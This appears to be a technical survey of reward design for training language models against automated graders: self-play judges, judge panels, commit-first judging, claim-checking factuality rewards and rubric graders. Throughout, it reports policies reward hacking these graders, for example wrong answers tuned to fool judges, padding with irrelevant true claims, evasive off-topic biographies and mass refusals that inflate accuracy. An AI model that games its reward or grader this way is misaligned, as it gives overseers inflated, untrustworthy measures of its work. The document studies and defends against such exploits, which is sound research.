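Zhou studied grading without reference answers using self-play, in which one model both writes and grades the answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then judged each answer. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and trained the model to prefer the accepted one, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The main experiment had two rounds of 128 questions each, and Zhou ran it three times.

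The policy had to answer in a short format without reasoning first. This kept its accuracy near 20% on problems it mostly gets right when it can reason, so there were many wrong answers the judge could accept.

To measure accuracy, Zhou compared the final answers with the official solutions. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to this check. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the official solutions, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate. This suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflation, not the training method.

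The wrong answers became more convincing in a different way from Su's. The ones the judge accepted became shorter on average, with a clean structure but wrong arithmetic. A developer who knew about Su's run and watched for headings and long answers would have seen nothing unusual.

Zhou also gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

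| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Although the policy had trained against only one judge, all three became more likely to accept its wrong answers. The increase was much smaller for Llama than for the others. Even so, a panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run, the panel's best of three, and 65% on average.

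### Why a panel of judges doesn't solve it

A panel of judges works well if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers, independently of one another, only 12.5% of wrong answers would be accepted by all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Now suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible to all three judges, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers overall, but all three now accept about 36% of them, nearly all plausible. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the same panel passes 73% of them, because every error is now the kind that each judge usually accepts.

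Zhou's figures show both effects. Before training, independent judges with the same error rates would have unanimously accepted 24% of the wrong answers, while the real panel accepted 44%. After training, independent judges would have accepted 47%, and the real panel accepted 55%. The judges' individual error rates then accounted for most of the wrong answers the panel accepted, and the overlap between their errors added eight percentage points. Of the 255 wrong answers that the whole panel newly accepted after training, 117 were on questions where no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

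Zhou proves a more general version of this. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Then no voting rule will reject errors that all the judges find plausible, provided that an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. This includes majority and unanimity rules. The proof assumes that the judges share a single scale of plausibility, which is a simplification, but the training results are consistent with its conclusion. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a larger judge that had no part in the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

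Judges share many errors even when no policy is trying to please them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges counted for only as much as about 2.2 independent votes, and by this formula no number of similar judges could count for more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, and people also disagreed on some of the questions, so the correlation may be different for plain facts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had judges choose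 the better of two answers, found a lower correlation of 0.21. Ten judges still counted for only about 3.5 independent votes, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

To be useful, an extra judge would therefore need a different source of information, such as a reference or a search engine. Another model that reads the same answer and decides whether it looks right adds much less.

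### Making the judge answer first

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, sometimes approved wrong answers to simple mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. In a small test, it misjudged 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to reason step by step cut the errors to 6, and supplying its own earlier answer as a reference cut them to 3.

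Zhou applied the same idea to answers from a policy that had already learned to exploit the judge. Telling the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain still left a false positive rate of 0.719. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. The false positive rate fell to 0.012. The sample was only 128 questions, so 0.012 means the judge accepted about one wrong answer, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

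The policy's answer was in the prompt both times, so hiding it was not what made the difference. With the recompute prompt, the judge could let the answer in front of it influence its working, and then find that its "own" solution agreed. Committing first gives it something to compare against. It can then accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself, so for a judge that answers independently,

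false positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy.

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so the ceiling is 0.07. The rate with the recompute prompt was ten times higher, so the judge cannot have been solving the problems independently, regardless of its instructions. Developers can use the same comparison to detect this influence in other judges.

Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has finished also worked. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used it as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented the exploit, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

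Some of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma policy, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 and could reason. But Zhou describes the original comparison as differing only in whether the judge committed to an answer first, so the extra reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation.

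### How far Zhou's result reaches

The large gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth depended on suppressing the policy's reasoning. When the policy could reason, it was right 76–88% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. Whether the exploit appeared also depended partly on chance, since only three of the five runs in the Gemma experiment showed it. The policies and judges all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the training was on school mathematics.

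Zhou found a similar effect in programming, with no training involved. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs per problem, then acted as the judge and chose among them. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate for the chosen programs and their pass rate on hidden tests grew from 20 to 59 points.

The one factual test showed no sign of exploitation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge slightly understated the policy's accuracy. But the policy was right 89% of the time, so the judge could have overstated its accuracy by at most 11 points. The result doesn't show that a reference-free judge is safe on factual questions the policy usually gets wrong, where a developer would most want a factuality reward to work. Whether the mathematics result carries over to those questions is still untested.

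### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Having the judge commit to its own answer first helps only to the extent that the judge can answer the question correctly. In Zhou's programming test, it reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. It increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of its own programs wrong.

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) found the same problem with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Another Claude model wrote programs in batches, and a search kept those with the best combined score from visible tests and the judge. Gozel then checked all of them against hidden tests.

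In one task, a program had to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The search settled on programs that also merged intervals with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. With an ordinary grading prompt, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. In one verdict, Opus correctly described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When Opus had to commit to its own solution first, no program in either run scored highly and failed the hidden tests.

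In the other task, reading durations from text, the remedy made the problem worse. Opus's own solution accepted malformed input, and the number of bad programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of these runs, the programs ended up passing the same share of hidden checks as Opus's faulty solution, which Gozel describes as the search converging on the judge's mistake.

Gozel recommends asking the judge to solve a few tasks before using it, which costs pennies. On the interval task, the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three attempts and Opus in one of three. Haiku was also much harder to fool under the ordinary prompt, where only 4 of the 96 programs in its run scored highly but failed the hidden tests, so a bigger judge is not always safer. Opus's clean result on the interval task depended on committing to a correct solution, and its low success rate suggests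 that this was partly luck. The study used only four small tasks, two of which showed no exploitation under any prompt, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated graders.

The remedy is also rare in the software that developers are likely to copy. Gozel examined 24 suitable judge prompts and examples from eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found none that made the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the one it was grading. Nine had the judge work through the problem when it could already see that answer, an approach for which Zhou still found a false positive rate of 0.719.

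The judge's ignorance could matter more for factual questions than for school mathematics, because more reasoning is unlikely to supply a date that the judge never learned. If a judge knew the answers to 40% of a set of obscure questions and committed to a wrong answer on the rest, a policy that learned to reproduce its answers would receive full reward on every question but be right on only 40%. Correct answers to the other 60% would receive no reward. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, giving GPT-4o its own answers as references barely helped it grade the questions it got wrong, while expert references helped a great deal.

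Having the judge commit to its own answer first also requires a final answer short enough to match. Zhou leaves open how to extend the method to longer answers, such as a biography, where the judge and the policy could each write fifty true sentences with few in common.

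## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Most sentences in a biography contain facts that someone could look up, even though the biography has no final answer that a judge could compare with its own. In claim decomposition, a program splits the text into single factual claims and searches for evidence on each one. A language model then labels each claim by whether the evidence supports it, and a formula turns the labels into a score. The simplest score is factual precision, the share of extracted claims labeled as supported.

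The policy still chooses which claims to make, and most known exploits of these rewards come from that choice. A policy can raise its precision by saying less, or by adding true statements the user didn't ask for.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

Researchers developed these pipelines to evaluate finished models and only later used them as rewards. FActScore, from 2023, splits biographies into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each and looks for support in Wikipedia. Its way of extracting facts does not carry over to other subjects, according to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

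SAFE, from 2024, handles other subjects. It rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, drops this relevance check on the grounds that it threw out many claims worth checking. It extracts only verifiable claims, using the neighbouring sentences to interpret each one, and compares them with web search results. Without a relevance check, a true but irrelevant claim counts as much as a relevant one, which becomes a serious problem once a policy trains against the score.

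Speed was the first obstacle to using VeriScore as a reward. The original program took about two minutes per answer, and reinforcement learning needs scores for thousands of answers. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Meta, cut this to under five seconds by processing the claims in parallel, with 32 H100 GPUs serving the language model that extracts and checks them. The method still requires many searches and a lot of computation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Baidu, measured about 33 web searches and 334,000 input tokens per answer for VeriScore, and about 52 searches for FActScore.

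### Where each step goes wrong

Claim extraction is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. VeriScore also treated bare song titles as claims, and it gave one biography separate credit for calling its subject "a community leader" and "an community leader". Two of the researchers checked 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

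The search can miss evidence for a true claim, which then gets the same label as a false one. To see how much the source matters, the researchers checked the claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web. Measured precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A developer therefore has to decide how much to reward claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

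VeriScore's support verdicts were too strict. Where the two human checkers agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. They agreed on only 78% of claims, and the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these rates may not hold for ordinary answers. Most of the answers also came from models that had not trained against VeriScore. A policy trained against it for a long time might find the kinds of false claim it accepts.

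Finally, a precision score doesn't measure how much information an answer contains. After training with FAITH, a method designed around short questions, a model answered requests for a biography in about three words, down from 274. Its precision was the highest of the six models compared, at 37%, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims.

Evaluators often use F1@K to correct for this. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number expected in a good answer. FAITH scored about 0.04 on F1@K, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model. But K is usually the median number of claims written by the models being compared, so adding or removing a model changes every model's score. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, this alone changed the F1@K of identical answers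 by more than 0.1.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues published the best-known reward of this kind in August 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. If *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [preferred to a reference response].

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail. The bracket is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the "reference response", and 0 otherwise. The reference response is the original model's own response, not a known correct answer. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

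Suppose a policy can write an answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, or cut it down to the 10 claims it is surest of, all supported. Without the relevance term, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | First term | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 claims supported | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 10 of 10 claims supported | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.15 |

At λ = 0.01, the policy gets a higher reward by dropping 30 true claims along with the 10 unsupported ones. At λ = 0.1, the answers with and without those claims get nearly the same reward.

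Adding claims can also raise the first term. One more claim raises it, on average, whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than the current value of F/(T + 1). In the longer answer, any claim with a better than 78% chance raises the term. The safest claims are often general truths with little bearing on the question, but they still count in full.

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost no information about Wildes.

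The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights on the terms to measure what each contributes. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
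| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper warns that rewarding precision alone makes answers shorter and less detailed, but that did not happen here, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The 1 in the denominator may partly explain the rise, because it limits an answer with one supported claim to a score of 0.5, while an answer with ten can score 0.91. Detail was lost in the stage before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers and its supported claims fell to 17.5.

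Answers became less relevant during reinforcement learning. Adding the detail term to the reward raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but it lowered the answers' win rate as judged by GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained more statements that were general and correct but irrelevant, as the algebra would predict. Rewarding relevance as well as precision restored the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The researchers chose this version as their main model, so their headline result comes from a reward with no separate term for detail (λ = 0).

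The precision figures are uncertain because the final evaluation used the original VeriScore, which has the same basic method as the grader used in training but different language models, and no people checked the results. The gain from 45.0% to 68.1% therefore shows an increase in what this type of grader accepts, and nobody has measured how far that differs from what is true. Reinforcement learning accounts for only about half of the gain, since the imitation stage had already raised precision to 55.9%.

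### True claims about the wrong subject

With μ at 0.1, relevance can add at most 0.1 to the reward, which is not always enough to make a relevant answer outscore an evasive or off-topic one. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with the same reward but initially left out the relevance term. When prompted for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, this model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him and a general description of what garden designers do. That answer earned 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A relevant biography with 30 of 40 claims supported would earn 0.73, or 0.83 with the full relevance bonus, so the evasive answer would still score higher. When prompted about a humorist called Shaolin, the model generated a description of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

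Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and note that 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. But that was the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers, which ranged from about 36% to 46%. The model's average reward also barely rose during training, from 0.704 to 0.718. These results show that the reward gives credit for irrelevant claims, but not that this short training run led the model to make more of them. The falling win rates in the ablation by Chen and colleagues are better evidence that training can do so.

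One remedy is to make irrelevant claims count against precision. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a reward that counts a piece of an answer towards precision only if it is both factually correct and necessary. The reward combines precision with the share of required content that the answer covers, again using a harmonic mean, so a policy cannot do well by padding or by leaving out required content. This requires a grader that can tell what is necessary. When Amatya and colleagues tried a language model as a relevance filter, human checkers confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so a reward based on that filter would often punish relevant claims.

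When the policy can see the source documents, its safest claims are sentences copied from them, because the check will find nearly all of these supported. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that policies exploit rewards for faithfulness to sources in this way, and that common defences only lead to a different exploit.

### Paying only for answers without errors

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues propose replacing fractional scores with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer receives 1 if the grader finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The lead author is Tong Chen, not Xilun Chen, who led the Meta study.

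Before training, the researchers collect up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a search program picks the eight passages from these pages that best match the policy's answer. The grader, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer for conflicts with the passages, without splitting it into claims. This method grades two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. It is also less strict, because it accepts claims that the passages don't mention.

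The table shows the results for two Qwen3 models. The false-claim rate is the average share of claims that a separate check found unsupported on two sets of long-answer questions. AlpacaEval uses ordinary requests and measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers.

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B, false claims | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B, false claims | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
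| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 37.7% | 43.0 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% in the paper's introduction is for the larger model on biographies only. In those biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model seems to have removed mostly false claims.

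Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that continuous scores invite reward hacking because they give partial credit, which a policy can increase by adding irrelevant truths or by replacing specific statements with vague, trivially true ones. They also think these scores are more sensitive to writing style and to errors in retrieval and checking.

GRPO can make that sensitivity worse. If four answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if two had failed completely and two had succeeded. The difference of 0.02 might come only from an extra claim in the extractor's list. With an all-or-nothing reward, four equally good answers usually tie, so they don't affect the update. The Meta team left out the division, but Chen, Asai and colleagues kept it, which may have made the continuous reward perform worse in their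 experiments.

There are other reasons to think the comparison was unfavourable to continuous scores. The researchers mention no relevance term in their account of the VeriScore baseline, and Chen and colleagues had found that answers also got worse without one. The researchers say they stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, but the VeriScore model lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval, so they evidently did not hold both models to the same limit.

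A yes-or-no score does not prevent exploitation by itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no score with a threshold of 0.5, and the answers still got worse. They also had their own grader rate answers from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to write in styles that the grader overrated. They conclude that their reward works because it is binary and judges the answer as a whole.

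### Why all-or-nothing rewards shorten answers

If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all ten claims in a ten-claim answer are correct 60% of the time, and all fifty in a fifty-claim answer 8% of the time. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an answer with no claims is sure to pass, and adding a claim can't raise the expected reward and lowers it if the claim has any chance of failing. Meta's formula does raise the expected reward when the added claim is safer than average.

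To keep the policy from ending up there, Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model. During training, the policy maximizes

reward − β × drift,

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's. Changing the odds between two answers that both pass adds drift without adding reward. In the ideal case, training would therefore make failing answers rarer and leave the relative odds of the passing ones as they were.

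Even then, answers would get shorter. Suppose the original model writes ten claims half the time and fifty claims the other half, and each claim has the same 95% chance of passing. If training removed every failing answer and changed nothing else, 89% of the remaining answers would be short ones, because short answers pass more often. The penalty limits the pressure to write shorter answers but cannot remove it.

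In one test, setting β to 0.001 let the policy learn very short, uninformative answers, which scored well on factuality and badly on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. But the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem, so a developer can't assume that a value that works for one model will work for another.

Without the penalty, a model can learn to drop many true claims along with the false ones. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and Xiaomi, gave full reward only if the reference documents supported every claim, with deductions for formatting errors and for answers containing little information. On LongFact, a set of questions about many subjects, training cut their Qwen3-4B model's claims from 22.6 to 14.7 per answer and raised the share that were correct from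 89.9% to 97.3%. Multiplying these figures gives about 20 correct claims per answer before training and 14 after. The missing penalty may not be the only reason for the loss, because this grader also required support for each claim, while the grader of Chen, Asai and colleagues looked only for contradictions.

Wang and colleagues tried two other rewards to keep answers detailed. The first rewarded the policy when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly changed the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge nearly always rated the new ones higher. The second rewarded the policy according to its number of claims relative to the original answer. The policy then wrote more, but it was the least accurate version on all three long-answer tests.

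They also compared the all-or-nothing score with the fraction of supported claims. Using the fraction gave a slightly higher share of correct claims and about the same share of answers with no errors. This is at odds with the view that partial credit causes the damage.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both kinds of reward and tested them on five sets of long-answer questions. The scores below are average F1@K values multiplied by 100, so they reflect detail as well as precision.

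| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The fractional and all-or-nothing rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, while the gain over the starting model ranges from slightly negative to more than six points. The choice of model mattered far more here than the choice of reward.

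The result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with that of Chen, Asai and colleagues. If a model keeps its true claims and drops half of its false ones, F1@K should rise too. Luo and colleagues ran both rewards as baselines for their own method, which teaches a model to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to answer from the reliable steps. Their method beat both rewards on all four models. Luo and colleagues had less reason to tune the baselines than the original teams did, so the near tie between the two rewards is probably more informative than the lack of improvement on the smaller Qwen models.

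Amatya and colleagues made the first independent attempt to reproduce five factuality methods, including Meta's, and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained the same Llama model with each method, none improved it substantially. On biographies, precision with Meta's reward rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the original paper reports a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. But the reproduction ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it provides little evidence about what the full training would achieve.

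The methods' rewards often disagreed when each was used to score every model's answers. The reward from FLAME, an earlier method based on factual precision, scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. Scoring a few existing answers with a new reward before training would take little effort and would reveal this sort of problem.

The choice of the grader's language model can also matter. In early trials, Wang and colleagues got worse results with Gemini-Flash as the grader than with GPT-OSS-120B, which was stricter. Few companies have described the graders behind their released products. OpenAI's account of its web-connected grader covers evaluation, and the Meta, Baidu and Xiaomi studies are research experiments on small and medium-sized models.

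### Rewarding single steps and known facts

All the rewards so far give one score to the whole answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence of the model's reasoning separately. A sentence gets +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. They add the average of these scores to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They also adjust the training update so that it makes contradicted sentences less likely even when the answer scores above average, and reinforces supported sentences even when the answer scores below average.

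With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from hallucinated ones, its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The method did better than ordinary GRPO with the same reward, which suggests that adjusting single sentences helped. But it needs suitable evidence for every training question. Li and Ng used question sets that come with the relevant Wikipedia passages, and their tests did not include long answers such as biographies.

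Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also reward facts in the reasoning, but count only the supported ones. A correct answer earns 2, while a wrong one earns −1 plus a bonus of one fifteenth for each supported fact, capped at 1. A policy can therefore cancel the penalty for a wrong answer by including 15 supported facts in its reasoning, even if it also includes false ones.

One model's reported accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, but this measure excludes questions that the model declines to answer. When Amatya and colleagues ran the released model on 500 of the questions, they found a similar rise in accuracy, but the share of refusals had gone from 10% to 93% and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

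Li and colleagues at Baidu tried to solve the brevity problem by working out in advance what the model knows. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist. During training, the policy earns reward for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it. A small model trained on the supported and refuted claims also scores everything the policy writes for truthfulness, so the reward needs no searches during training. Scoring takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore on the same setup. Preparing the checklists and training the small model takes about 20 hours, but developers can reuse both.

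Neither part of the reward works well alone. The table shows results on LongFact for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1. The win rate is against the original model.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% |
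| Both | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% |

The high win rates partly reflect a weak baseline, since the original model in this experiment had no training in following instructions. A second experiment started from a model that had this training. Training it with FActScore alone gave a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised this to 70.3%, and training with the Baidu reward gave 79.3%.

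At Meta, rewarding more claims had the opposite effect, and the answers did worse with the judge. The starting points may explain the difference. On one of Baidu's tests, FActScore training had made the model leave out more facts, so there was useful detail to restore. Meta's policy was already adding supported claims, so a further reward for detail encouraged padding. Before adding a reward for more claims, a developer should therefore check whether the policy's answers are too short or already full of irrelevant facts.

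The checklist in the Baidu reward contains only facts that the original model could already produce, so it does not reward the policy for learning new ones. The truthfulness model also scores claims without looking anything up, so it has the same weakness as a reference-free judge: it relies mostly on plausibility for claims unlike those in its training data.

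## Strengthening the grader with rubrics, reasoning, critics and internal signals

Developers who find that a policy is exploiting its grader usually try to build a better grader. The new grader might follow a detailed rubric, reason before judging, work with a second model that looks for errors, or use a model's internal signals instead of its text. Each of these approaches has outperformed a simpler grader in at least one experiment, but some policies trained against them learned to exploit new weaknesses.

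### Rubrics and the graders that apply them

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer names three symptoms and another that it advises seeing a doctor. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight.

If a criterion describes a fault, the answer earns its weight by avoiding the fault.

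*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes two ways rubric-based rewards can fail. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, in which case even a perfect grader would reward bad answers.

To study the grader's mistakes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the grader since the last check that all three panel models rejected.

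| Grader used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical questions, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

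The starting levels in the table are weak evidence of exploitation by themselves, because a grader that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every check, even if the policy has learned nothing. The rise is better evidence, although part of it may come from real improvements running out, which would make mistakes a larger share of the new credits.

Training with the weak grader also brought some improvement. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316. A developer who could afford only the weak grader would therefore still have benefited from using it, and more so by stopping early.

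Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 criteria that graders had wrongly marked as met by type of mistake. In about a third of cases, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In others, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the required claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about one seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might therefore help both strong and weak graders, though the study did not test this.

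The panel isn't clearly a better grader than GPT-OSS-120B. On separate answers that medical experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been correct.

### Worse answers under a correctly applied rubric

The medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B shows what a rubric can miss. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

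| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is probably because the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to faults it should avoid. Criteria for checking correctness had just 3.6%. Listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

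Suppose the policy adds a paragraph that meets a criterion worth 5% of the total weight, but an error in that paragraph makes the answer lose the full 3.6% for correctness. The reward still rises by 1.4 percentage points. Training pushed the policy in this direction, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The drop in factual correctness partly reflects length. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that included more of what the rubric asked for made more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no larger. The panel's judges were told to base the factual score on the number of false claims, and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, where one false sentence can do harm even if the rest of the answer is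 accurate. But a developer who tracked only factual precision, the share of claims that are true, might not have noticed anything wrong.

A stronger grader reduced the loss in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, compared with 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. In science, it fell by 0.31 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. Each figure comes from a single training run.

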